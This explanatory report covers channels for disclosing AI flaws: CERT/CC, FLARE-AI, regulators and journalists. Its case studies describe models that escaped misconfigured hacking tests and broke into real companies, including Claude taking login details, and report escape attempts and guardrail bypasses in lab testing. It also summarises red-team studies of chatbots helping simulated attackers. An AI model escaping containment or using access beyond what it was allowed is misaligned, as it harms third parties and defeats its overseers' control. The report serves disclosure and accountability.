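CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University, is the best-known coordinator. It takes reports through an online platform called VINCE, and its staff work with an AI security team at the university. Carnegie Mellon's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes the procedure for AI flaws. Staff review a report and, if they think it is warranted, arrange disclosure with the developers and other companies affected. They can also issue CVE numbers and publish notes. CERT/CC can check whether other companies' products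 share a problem found in one model. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI team, points out that the person who spots the problem doesn't normally do this.

CERT/CC has no legal power over vendors. Its long-standing policy is to publish a flaw 45 days after first contacting the vendor, with or without a patch, so its leverage comes from publicity, much like a journalist's. CERT/CC may not help the researcher with the cleaning advice, because the flaw she found is unlikely to qualify for a CVE number and the staff may decide not to handle it.

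MITRE mainly keeps records. It runs the CVE catalogue with funding solely from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. In October 2024 it also launched a scheme for organisations to share information about AI security incidents (IT Brew, 2024). The scheme's form has 53 fields and focuses on deliberate attacks, so it suits a company's security team better than a member of the public with a transcript.

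The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anybody, including anonymous ones, but it relies on news coverage. Daniel Atherton, one of its editors, told Time that even some incidents journalists cover never reach it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a similar monitor. The monitor's entry on a set of break-ins by Anthropic's models, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is an AI-generated summary with a warning that it does not represent the OECD's official views. The OECD has also designed a common reporting form. In 2025 some governments, such as the Dutch, used the form to share information internally, but the public could not submit it.

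These databases help people who study AI failures, but they are of little use to a finder whose flaw the press hasn't covered, because she would generally need a news story to get an entry.

The American government plans its own clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, to coordinate work on software vulnerabilities found by AI tools. Its purpose does not cover dangerous advice from AI systems. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

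### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

In 2024, Cattell and colleagues proposed *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure*, an equivalent of coordinated disclosure for model behaviour. Its four main parts would apply to the cleaning advice roughly as follows.

1. The developer publishes an extended model card, a document that sets out the model's intent (what it is for) and its scope (which uses it covers, and its known limits). If the card describes an assistant for everyday questions, advice on cleaning a floor falls within its scope.
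2. If the card leaves out a use that turns out to be common, the scope expands to include it. The developer could not reject the report merely because nobody had thought of household chemicals.
3. An automated process helps to reproduce the behaviour from the researcher's report, so that she and the developer do not have to argue over a screenshot.
4. If they still disagree, an independent panel decides whether the behaviour is a flaw.

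The panel is the most important change, because under an ordinary disclosure policy the developer judges complaints about its own product. But the developer would still write the model card, and could describe the model so narrowly that few answers counted as flaws. The second part is meant to prevent this, though somebody would have to decide when a use had become common.

Organisers tried the idea in August 2024 at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. Participants received model cards, submitted reports with statistical evidence through a dedicated platform and could take disputes to an independent panel. Longpre and colleagues consider this proof that structured outside testing is feasible at scale. The event is weaker evidence of what would happen with a reluctant company, since everyone at an organised event has presumably accepted the rules beforehand.

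Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) developed the proposal further by recommending a standard report that includes how often the bad output appears, and a central office, the Disclosure Coordination Center, to get reports to everyone concerned. At the time, Shayne Longpre told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that people either e-mailed a flaw to the developer and never heard of it again or denounced it on social media. In his view, neither method ensured a fix.

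### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI is a working version of the standard report. Before building it, Longpre and his colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems. Four belonged to AI developers (two of them to OpenAI), three belonged to CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE, and five were databases and similar projects, including the OECD's form. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The largest groups were academics (14) and people from AI developers (nine). Some of the security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had found. The list of organisations includes Thorn, which works on child safety, but no patient charity or newspaper, although such groups exposed the errors in Google's health summaries and New York's chatbot.

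The survey found five problems.

1. People could not easily find the right channel or learn what would happen to their report. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports.
2. Each system had its own scope and its own categories of harm. Even within OpenAI, more than one channel could cover the same flaw.
3. The forms asked for different things. One of OpenAI's had seven fields, against MITRE's 53.
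4. Recipients seldom shared reports. Eight systems had some coordination with other organisations, but there was little evidence that developers told competitors about a flaw that might affect them too.
5. Almost none gave guidance on material that is illegal to possess.

FLARE-AI's form has eight steps. It opens with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the flaw involves such material, the form sends the person to the proper authorities and does not accept the report. Otherwise, the answers determine which questions appear next. Only six fields are compulsory, and the longest version has about 30.

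The researcher with the cleaning advice would name both chatbots. The form would then link to the two companies' policies to help her cite the rule that the answer breaks. At the end she would download a finished report and see a list of suggested recipients, with both developers and any relevant coordinators and databases already selected. She could remove any of them. The report is machine-readable, so recipients can load it directly into their own systems.

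Much of this last step does not work yet. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released the system on 1 July as a public demonstration that delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). For other organisations, it produced the report and the list, and the finder had to send the report. According to Carnegie Mellon University, VINCE is one of the channels connected to the system. FLARE-AI's developers have left it to future research to measure its effect on reporting rates and on how quickly companies respond, so nobody knows yet whether it leads to more fixes.

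Even with every connection working, FLARE-AI could not make anyone act, and a company could ignore even a well-organised report. Longpre and colleagues describe the system as a tool for coordination and do not format its reports for regulators such as the EU's AI Office. The system also keeps no copy of a report by default. This avoids creating a central list of unfixed flaws that attackers could steal, but it also means nobody can use FLARE-AI's records to count the reports that companies leave unanswered.

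### One fault at Irregular, four announcements

In the summer of 2026, one fault affected four AI companies, and the public learned about it piece by piece. The security firm Irregular supplied hacking exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The models' instructions ruled out internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In some exercises, the fictional company had the same name as a real one, and the model broke into the real company's computers.

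Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the fault was found. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a different test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs, starting on 23 July. It had found three incidents by the next day, and it told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. In the most serious incident, Claude had taken login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. The two organisations that Anthropic was able to contact had not noticed anything.

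| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 July | Anthropic told Irregular |
| 29 July | Irregular told OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic published its account |
| 4 August | OpenAI published its own |
| By 7 August | Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into a company in Irregular's tests |
| 18 September | Google confirmed three break-ins from May |

OpenAI (2026) gives the date it heard from Irregular, and Irregular told Sabin (2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*) that it had notified all the relevant labs in late July. So all four companies knew within days of each other, but their announcements were spread over seven weeks. In early August, Martin (2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*) asked whether any other clients had the same problem, but Irregular's spokesperson would not go into details.

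The delay affected how people understood the danger. Constantin (2026) observes in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that four companies losing control of four models sounds like a problem with the models, whereas one badly configured test is largely a problem with a supplier. People who track AI incidents for a living needed to know which it was. A coordinator could have told every affected company at the same time, proposed one date and published one account.

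A coordinator could not have forced Google to take part, however. Google thought the break-ins did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), and confirmed them only once The Wall Street Journal had the story. The Journal's reporting thus led Google to disclose the break-ins, but Irregular said it had resolved all known issues weeks earlier, and the companies had found the fault without an outsider's report.

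### What developers must report

Several new laws require AI developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, but they don't give outsiders any right to a fix.

| Law | What the developer must report | Deadline | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, since January 2026 |
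| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents, to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No, from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents, to the AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Yes, since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents, to a national authority | Normally 15 days; 10 for a death | No, postponed to December 2027 or later |

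The last row covers systems used for purposes such as hiring or medical devices. The national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of a notification, which is the strictest duty on a regulator in the table. The rules were due to apply in August 2026, but that May negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them.

The Californian threshold is very high. A critical safety incident generally involves death or injury after somebody steals a model or its developer loses control of it, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Some cases in which a model deceives its developer also count. Stolen login details and a few hundred rows of data probably don't, so the Irregular break-ins could have stayed secret in California.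 The cleaning advice would not count even if it put a user in hospital.

These laws also do little to protect the people who find flaws. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, Disclose.io (2026) examined ten state bills on advanced AI and found that all regulated developers but none offered a safe harbor for AI-assisted security research. Under a Michigan bill, for example, large developers would have to treat a cyberattack "assisted by a foundation model" as a critical risk. A cautious developer might respond by blocking requests from honest researchers as well.

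### What an outsider can file

The routes below were all open in December 2026.

| Where to complain | Who may file | About what | What must happen, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission | Anyone | Unfair or deceptive business practices | The FTC stores the complaint for investigators; it does not resolve individual cases and has no deadline |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Any member of the public | Critical safety incidents | The office may review the report but need not |
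| National authorities under the EU AI Act | Anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the act | Breaches of the act | The authority must take the complaint into account; no fixed deadline |
| The EU's AI Office | Companies that build on another firm's general-purpose model; staff and other insiders through a whistleblowing tool | Breaches of the rules for such models | No fixed deadline for a decision |
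| Data-protection authorities in the EU | The person whose data is at stake | Misuse of personal data, including false statements about that person | The authority must investigate as far as appropriate; after three months without news, the person can go to court |
| Ofcom, under Britain's Online Safety Act | Anyone; certain organisations can also file a "super-complaint" about a widespread problem | Illegal content, and content harmful to children, on the services the act covers | Ofcom does not settle individual complaints but must respond to an eligible super-complaint |
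| Online platforms, under the US Take It Down Act | The person shown, or someone acting for them | Intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones | The platform must remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request; the FTC enforces this |

Of the rights with deadlines, only those in the last two rows, on data and on intimate images, are of much use to an individual, and only if she is the person affected. The Take It Down Act lets her have a picture removed, but the generator that made it may go on making others.

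The researcher who reported the cleaning advice has a weaker position. She isn't the victim, the answer contains no personal data, and the advice is probably not illegal content. Her best option in the United States is an FTC complaint based on the company's own promises. If the company advertises the chatbot as safe for families and the chatbot recommends making a poisonous gas in 6 of 40 trials, the advertising may be deceptive. The FTC can use that argument without deciding what a language model should say about household chemicals.

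### The FTC's subpoenas

Shane Jones's 2024 letter to the FTC led to no known action, but the agency can be much more forceful. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, as part of an investigation begun that summer. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that later in October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

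The subject and timing of the investigation suggest that the summer's break-ins prompted it. If so, the FTC learned of the problem from the companies' own announcements and the news coverage of them, and an outsider's complaint played little part. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The FTC can subpoena executives to testify, which no journalist or coordinator can do, but it would have to reach a settlement or win a case before it could require a change.

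### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of X began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis or less clothing. Grok posted the results publicly, and some showed children. Because the press, regulators and the company all acted within a few weeks, the order of events gives some idea of which pressure worked.

| Date in 2026 | Press and regulators | X and xAI |
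|---|---|---|
| 2 January | Reuters reported a flood of such images and counted 102 requests for bikini pictures in ten minutes; French ministers alerted prosecutors; India gave X 72 hours to report on its measures | xAI answered Reuters with "Legacy Media Lies" |
| 5 January | Ofcom contacted X and demanded an explanation by 9 January | |
| 8 January | The European Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok | |
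| 9 January | Three American senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores | X restricted Grok's image tools on the platform to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok | |
| 12 January | Ofcom opened a formal investigation | |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opened an investigation | X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothes, for any user |
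| 26 January | The European Commission opened a formal investigation | |

News coverage alone doesn't seem to have made the company act. xAI dismissed the Reuters report, and X left the tool open to everyone for another week. It imposed the first restriction on the day Ofcom's deadline expired, and the second after two countries had blocked Grok and within hours of California's announcement. Legal pressure probably determined both dates, though nobody can separate the effects of Ofcom, California and the risk of removal from app stores.

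But the regulators might not have moved so quickly without the coverage. In August 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and other groups had asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate xAI's image generator, which had a "spicy" mode for sexual content. The complaint apparently led to no public action before the January scandal. The scandal concerned much the same subject, but this time millions of people could see the pictures and ministers had to answer questions about them. The press and X's own users made the matter urgent, and governments then made a threat that the company took seriously.

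The fix was incomplete. The first restriction left the tool available to anyone who paid. After the second, nine Reuters reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and colleagues and told it that the people shown had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and for 29 of 43 later that month. The rate fell from 82% to 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. Grok's public account on X was posting fewer such pictures, so the company had mainly fixed the publicly visible part of the problem.

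The law has also had gaps. Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate how the separate Grok service created illegal images, because of the way the Online Safety Act applies to chatbots. Britain's data-protection authority opened an investigation into X and xAI that month, and its Irish counterpart then opened one into X. In the May 2026 agreement on the AI Act, EU negotiators added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, and gave companies until 2 December to comply.

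### Are regulators too slow?

People who go to the press often say that a regulator would take years, and for formal decisions they are largely right. The European Commission opened an investigation into X under its law on online platforms in December 2023 and imposed the first fine two years later. A chatbot may go through several versions in that time. Some complaints have had no visible effect, such as the Patient Information Forum's report to Ofcom on Google's health summaries. The letter from 28 states about sexual role-play also did not lead Meta to drop its passage on "sensual" chats.

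Regulators can also act within days. Ofcom gave X four days to explain itself, not much longer than a journalist might allow. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding clearer privacy information, a way for people to object to their data being used for training, and an age check. OpenAI made these changes long before the authority finished its investigation.

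In the fast cases, the authority set a short deadline or threatened to cut off the service without waiting for a final ruling. Officials are most likely to do that when the harm is serious and the public already knows about it, and an unknown finder can't count on either. The cleaning advice might be serious enough, but the public hasn't heard of it, so the FTC probably wouldn't read her complaint for some time.

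She still has good reason to file a complaint. Filing is free, generally doesn't bind her to silence as a bounty might, and creates a dated record outside the company's control. If someone is later hurt, neither the company nor the regulator can easily claim that no one had warned them.

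## Taking the finding to a journalist

A regulator may not read the researcher's complaint for months, and the company may never answer her report. A journalist can often get a reply from the company within days, though it may be only a statement.

### Why companies answer a request for comment

In September 2025, CCDH reported 20 harmful ChatGPT answers through OpenAI's content form and got one unspecific reply in two weeks. Six months later, it released tests of ten chatbots jointly with CNN. Hart (2026) reports in *Chatbots encouraged ‘teens’ to plan shootings in study* that OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Character.AI all responded. The subject was more alarming this time, but CCDH had no more power over OpenAI than it had in September, and the main difference was that a broadcaster was about to publish.

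A journalist's questions about a flaw go to the company's communications staff, whose job is to answer them. They usually don't know whether the chatbot gives the dangerous advice, so they have to ask the people who run the product. Lawyers and executives may also want to approve the company's public response, so the flaw can reach somebody with the authority to order a fix. A report submitted through a form goes to an analyst, who can close it without anyone else noticing.

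The company doesn't control the journalist's deadline. If it ignores the questions, the journalist publishes the story anyway and notes that the company did not reply. The readers may include parents choosing a chatbot, a school about to pay for one, and a senator's staff. A finder who sets her own disclosure deadline puts the same kind of pressure on the company, but far fewer people are likely to read what she publishes.

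A company's communications staff can also answer a journalist by the deadline without anyone changing the product. xAI answered Reuters' questions about Grok with three dismissive words and left the tool open to everyone for another week, though Meta did delete its passages on "sensual" chats after Reuters asked about them.

### When to call, and on what terms

The researcher should normally report the flaw to the company first and keep proof of the date. Any reporter will ask whether the company knew, and the story is stronger if it ignored a warning. There is no settled waiting period for behavioural flaws. If a model gives advice that could poison someone, two or three weeks without a reply, despite one reminder, seems long enough to wait. She need not wait that long if people are already getting hurt.

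A health or consumer reporter may understand the danger better than a reporter who covers AI, and may receive fewer tips about chatbots. The person who found the flaw could also take the transcript to a poison control centre or a consumer group. Staff there can confirm the danger and may already know journalists, as the patient groups that worked with The Guardian on Google's health summaries did.

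A source should agree on terms with a reporter before describing the flaw, because the reporter is not bound by conditions added afterwards. "On background" usually means that the reporter may use the information without naming the source, and "off the record" usually means that the reporter may not publish it. Journalists use these phrases differently, so spelling out what each side means is safer.

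She can offer the story to one outlet, which gives that outlet a good reason to spend time on it, or to several under an *embargo*, an agreement not to publish before a set time. An embargo lets each newsroom test the chatbot and question the company without racing the others. It binds only reporters who have accepted it, so she should get their agreement before sending the findings. Common Sense Media seems to have briefed at least one outlet in advance about its tests of ChatGPT for Teens. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), which included an interview with the group and OpenAI's detailed objections, was on Axios by five in the morning, New York time, on the day of the release.

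### What to hand over, and how a newsroom checks it

The reporter needs the researcher's dated record, her correspondence with the company and the exact question she asked the chatbot, even if the published story leaves the question out. The researcher should also tell the reporter what she did not test and how often the chatbot answered safely. The company will look for these weaknesses, so the reporter should hear about them from her first.

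The failure rate is especially important because a reporter who sees only safe answers may drop the story. If the chatbot gives the dangerous advice 15% of the time, the chance of seeing only safe answers is 44% in five attempts and about 4% in 20.

Newsrooms vary in how thoroughly they check such findings. In 2025, CCDH researchers posed as vulnerable teenagers to test ChatGPT, and classified more than half of 1,200 answers as dangerous. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025). A reporter who reads the conversations can judge how bad the answers were, but not whether the share classified as dangerous is right, since that depends on how the group chose its questions and marked the answers. Reporters can also test the product themselves, as nine Reuters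 journalists did with Grok. CNN went further by running chatbot tests with CCDH in late 2025, which were released in March 2026. This gave CNN direct knowledge of the method, but also a stake in the results, so it could no longer serve as an independent check.

The reporter then sends the company the findings and a deadline to respond, which may be a few hours away for breaking news or more than a week away for an investigation. Several working days are better for a behavioural flaw, because staff with only an afternoon may not reproduce it and will probably send a defensive statement. The reporter's questions should include the model, the dates and the number of trials so that the company can run the same test.

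If the company announces a fix, someone has to check it. Before publication, the researcher and the reporter can agree to repeat the trials a month later, when the reporter might otherwise have moved on to another subject.

### Staying anonymous

If a source found a flaw by using a chatbot, the company may have a log of the conversation. If the reporter publishes the transcript or attaches it to the request for comment, staff can search for a distinctive sentence and may find the source's account, along with a name and a payment card.

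The researcher can reduce this risk by asking the reporter to reproduce the flaw with different wording, using the newsroom's own account, and to quote only that conversation. She should also remove her name and hidden file data from screenshots, and write to the reporter from a personal device through an encrypted messaging app. A reporter can promise to protect her identity, but legal protection for that promise varies by country and, in the United States, by state.

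### What the finder gives up

After the researcher hands over the material, she no longer decides what the story is about or when it runs. She may care most about the 15% rate, but the headline may be about a poisoned child. The reporter may hold the story for months, or publish it two days before the company had planned to release a fix.

Other outlets then rewrite the story, and details change. Desmarais (2026), in *Eight in 10 popular AI chatbots would help teenagers plan violent attacks*, reported that the CCDH tested nine chatbots instead of ten, omitting ChatGPT, the most widely used.

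If the flaw falls within a bounty's scope, talking to a reporter may also break the programme's confidentiality terms and lose her the reward. This hardly matters for the cleaning advice, because a reward was unlikely anyway.

### Ten chatbots and simulated attackers

Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* describes tests that CCDH and CNN released in March 2026. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland and used 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and bombings. In each conversation, two messages suggested that the user had violence in mind, and two more asked for help with it. The researchers ran every combination twice, which gave 72 answers per chatbot and 720 in all.

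The chatbots helped in about three-quarters of cases on average and discouraged the user in 12%, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. Only Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused in more than half of cases.

| Chatbot | Result | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Helped in 97% of answers | Meta "took immediate steps to fix the issue identified" |
| ChatGPT | Helped in 61% | OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since updated its model |
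| Gemini | Usually helped | Google said the tests used an older model that no longer powers Gemini |
| Copilot | Usually helped | Microsoft said new safety features had improved its answers |
| Character.AI | Usually helped, and encouraged violence in seven cases | The company pointed to its disclaimers and said the conversations were fictional |

OpenAI's objection has some force. With 72 answers, a measured rate of 61% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 50% to 72%, and the real uncertainty is larger because many of the answers came from the same conversations. Some requests, such as for a school map, would also be harmless coming from most people, so the tests measured whether a chatbot connected an ordinary request with the violent remarks before it. But Claude refused in 49 of its 72 answers, often enough to show that a chatbot can make that connection. The results are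 good evidence that the chatbots differed greatly, but weaker evidence of how often any of them would help a real attacker.

The delay before publication made it easier for the companies to reply. The researchers tested in November and December 2025, so by March Google and OpenAI could both point to newer models. Repeating even part of the test in the week of the request for comment would have shown whether those models did better.

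Meta's change is the most likely of those the companies mentioned to have come from the tests, because Meta linked it to the issue the researchers had identified. But Hart notes that Meta did not say what the fix was. Google and OpenAI replace their models regularly and might have done so without the tests. OpenAI was also under pressure over a school shooting in Canada whose perpetrator had reportedly used ChatGPT, and in April Florida opened a criminal investigation into the company over another shooting (Bond, 2026, *OpenAI is under scrutiny after two mass shooters used ChatGPT*).

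CCDH does not appear to have published a repeat of the violence tests. It was still using the result in October, when *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised the group's account of its testimony to the New York City Council, including the claim that eight in ten chatbots had helped plan violent attacks. The answers behind that figure were by then at least nine months old. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that 21 American prosecutors asked AI companies for stronger safeguards in December. The prosecutors evidently thought the problem remained, but their letters do not show how the ten chatbots would perform on the same test today.

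After OpenAI released GPT-5 as a safer model, CCDH repeated its earlier questions about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. The share of harmful answers had risen from 43% to 53%, according to Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European online safety network. The 43% is hard to reconcile with the "more than half" that CCDH reported in August 2025, so the two baselines probably come from different sets of answers. Even so, repeating the same questions is a better way to check a company's safety claim than relying on its announcement.

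### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and study features that it turns on for users it believes are 13 to 17. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had tested ChatGPT in July and early August, and after the launch it reran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* covers more than 4,000 prompts and rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18.

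ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play and generally gave no instructions for suicide or self-harm. But it failed to refer teenagers to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where the testers thought it should have. The institute expects a success rate of 95% on the five harms it considers most severe, and ChatGPT fell short on three of them.

OpenAI rejected much of this, and Fried set out its objections point by point. The table adds a test that could help settle each dispute.

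| Finding | OpenAI's reply | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| More than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's sent no alert, even when testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour | Many of the tests took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours | Link new accounts, wait two days and repeat the conversations |
| ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of warranted crisis referrals | OpenAI's own, larger data show that under-18s were seeing more hotline information | The share of teenagers in crisis who saw a hotline, before and after the launch |
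| Accounts registered to adults never switched to teen mode, even after the tester claimed to be 13 | Age prediction uses several signals and can take up to two weeks | Use the accounts as a teenager would for more than two weeks |
| Teenagers could leave the tutoring mode during hours their parents had set for it | OpenAI intended this | Nothing, because the two sides disagree about the feature's purpose |

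The dispute over alerts matters most, since a parent may rely on them. The institute received alerts only from accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics, and concluded that the system depends on an account's history. The same pattern would appear if OpenAI's explanation were correct, because those older accounts would have finished linking long before. The published results fit both explanations, but a test lasting a few days could distinguish them. OpenAI's hotline figures don't settle the second dispute either. If more teenagers raised the subject of suicide, ChatGPT could show hotlines more often and still fail to show them to the same proportion of those teenagers.

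Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it assesses, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). This is more likely to make it lenient towards OpenAI than harsh, though some of the money might come from OpenAI's competitors. The tests led to a public argument about specific features, in which OpenAI had to explain how its alerts and age checks work but did not announce any fix.

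### What the public gains

Press coverage lets users protect themselves before a company fixes anything. OpenAI acknowledged that linking takes several hours, so even if OpenAI was right about the cause, a parent who read about the alerts could decide the same day not to depend on them. The story also reached people who would never look at a risk assessment. AP covered it on the day of its release, and *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (Chatterjee, 2026) brought it to public radio audiences two days later.

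Lawmakers rely heavily on news stories about AI failures. In July 2026, two members of the Senate Special Committee on Aging (2026) wrote to the heads of AI companies about risks to older and disabled people. They listed six failures by AI products, four of them from news reports by Reuters, The New York Times and CBS. One was the death of a 76-year-old man who had set out to meet a chatbot that claimed to be a real person. The senators asked whether the companies track injuries and deaths among users, and gave them until the end of August to answer. The letters went to nine companies, according to Senator Kelly's office (*Kelly, Gillibrand Press AI Companies to Strengthen Protections for Seniors*), so reporting on a few products led to questions for much of the industry.

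Deaths may persuade politicians more than tests do. In June, Foushee and Thompson (2026) and 33 other members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their letter described shootings and suicides linked to the companies' chatbots but did not mention CCDH's tests. Finders may therefore find it harder to get political attention for a flaw before it has hurt anyone, which is the best time to fix it.

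Journalists can also uncover facts that nobody could find by testing a product. Axios reported on 26 September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had misbehaved, for example by bypassing guardrails or escaping from closed test environments (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). Unnamed sources told Axios that many of these incidents were not yet public. The companies had already disclosed these types of misbehaviour. Anthropic, for example, had just published that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs of a test whose task it could not otherwise solve. The Axios report added the scale of the investigations.

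The total is better evidence of how much the companies had to investigate than of how dangerous their models were. Some of the incidents came from tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, the count included failed attempts, and most had caused no known harm, so many were not incidents in the strict sense. Companies also run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, and a problem in 2% of 500,000 tests would produce 10,000 cases. Readers cannot check the count because it comes from unnamed sources.

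Within a day, Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026) linked the revelations to new calls for government action. Mills also reported that OpenAI was pausing training of its most capable models. But the pause followed several days of disclosures by OpenAI and stories in other outlets, so Axios's count probably didn't cause it.

Finally, a story leaves a dated public record of what the company knew and promised. If Meta AI still helps a simulated attacker next year, anyone can compare its answers with Meta's statement that it had taken steps to fix the issue. An assurance e-mailed privately to the person who found the flaw is much harder for others to use.

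### Which flaws make the news

Journalists need a story that readers will understand quickly, and this affects which flaws companies feel pressure to fix. In the violence tests, Perplexity's chatbot did worst, helping every time. But DeepSeek's had ended its advice on rifles with "Happy (and safe) shooting!", and the Irish Examiner used that line as its headline, while Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* opened with it. A flaw that shows up only in statistics is much less likely to get coverage. If a hiring program unfairly rejects older applicants, each rejection looks ordinary, and a reporter may need hundreds of applications to see the pattern.

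A product's fame also affects whether the press will cover its flaws. CCDH chose ten popular chatbots, and Common Sense Media assessed products from OpenAI and Google. Few readers have heard of the companies that sell data science platforms, and most of those in the Edinburgh sample had no reporting channel. Someone who finds a flaw in one of these platforms may therefore have no channel for reporting it to the company and be unable to interest a newspaper in it.

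Stories also tend to come from places with strong newsrooms. Deepa Gupta's complaint from India about Microsoft's Sydney became news only after a New York Times columnist had described similar behaviour. CCDH and CNN tested chatbots only in the United States and Ireland, both mainly English-speaking, so their results are weak evidence about safeguards in Bengali or Swahili.

Personal contacts also help. CCDH could work with CNN, and the head of Common Sense Media's institute could give Axios an interview, while a lone researcher may have to send cold e-mails to reporters who receive hundreds a day. Advocacy groups can help her, but they have their own interests. CCDH, for instance, uses its test results in a petition, *AI companies must stop putting people at risk*, that also collects e-mail addresses for its campaigns. Such a group has reason to prefer alarming findings that support its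 current campaign.

The researcher with the cleaning advice would find it fairly easy to interest a newspaper, because her finding is simple and frightening, it concerns popular chatbots, and she can demonstrate it in a few minutes. A Brazilian job applicant who suspects that a little-known screening program marks her down for her age would have a much harder time, even if that flaw harmed more people.

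## Deciding how much to publish

A newspaper that covers the cleaning advice has to name the chatbot and the danger, or its readers can't protect themselves. It could also print the exact question the researcher asked without doing much harm, because few people want a chatbot to give them bad cleaning advice. But if she had found a way to make the chatbot help with fraud, printing her prompt would give it to every fraudster who reads the paper.

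*Amplification* is the extra misuse that follows when coverage teaches more people about a flaw. A story that causes a lot of amplification can hurt more people than it protects, even if the company eventually fixes the flaw. Nobody seems to have measured amplification for chatbots, so most of the evidence comes from ordinary software.

### Who can use the details

Some flaws harm people who use a product normally. A public warning about these flaws helps at once, even if the company does nothing. Publishing the details helps too, because other people can repeat the test and parents can recognise the kind of question that gets a harmful answer.

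Other flaws do harm only when an attacker uses them. Rehberger's ChatGPT leak, for example, worked only if the victim opened a malicious chatbot or pasted in text the attacker had prepared. Users who knew about the leak could protect themselves by avoiding unfamiliar chatbots and texts from strangers, and only an attacker needed to know how to exploit it.

Even a warning sometimes does little to help the victims. If strangers feed a woman's photograph into an image generator, she can't protect herself by learning that its filter is weak. A news story helps her only if it makes the company or a government act, and until then it may send more people to the tool.

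The hardest flaws to classify are those where the user is also the person at risk. Giving an innocent-sounding reason for asking helped CCDH's testers get past ChatGPT's refusals, and a girl with an eating disorder could copy that approach from a published transcript. A reporter can leave out the messages that worked and still tell parents that the safeguards were easy to get around.

### Attacks after software disclosures

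In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș used data from 11 million computers to identify 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited before disclosure, for about ten months on average. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

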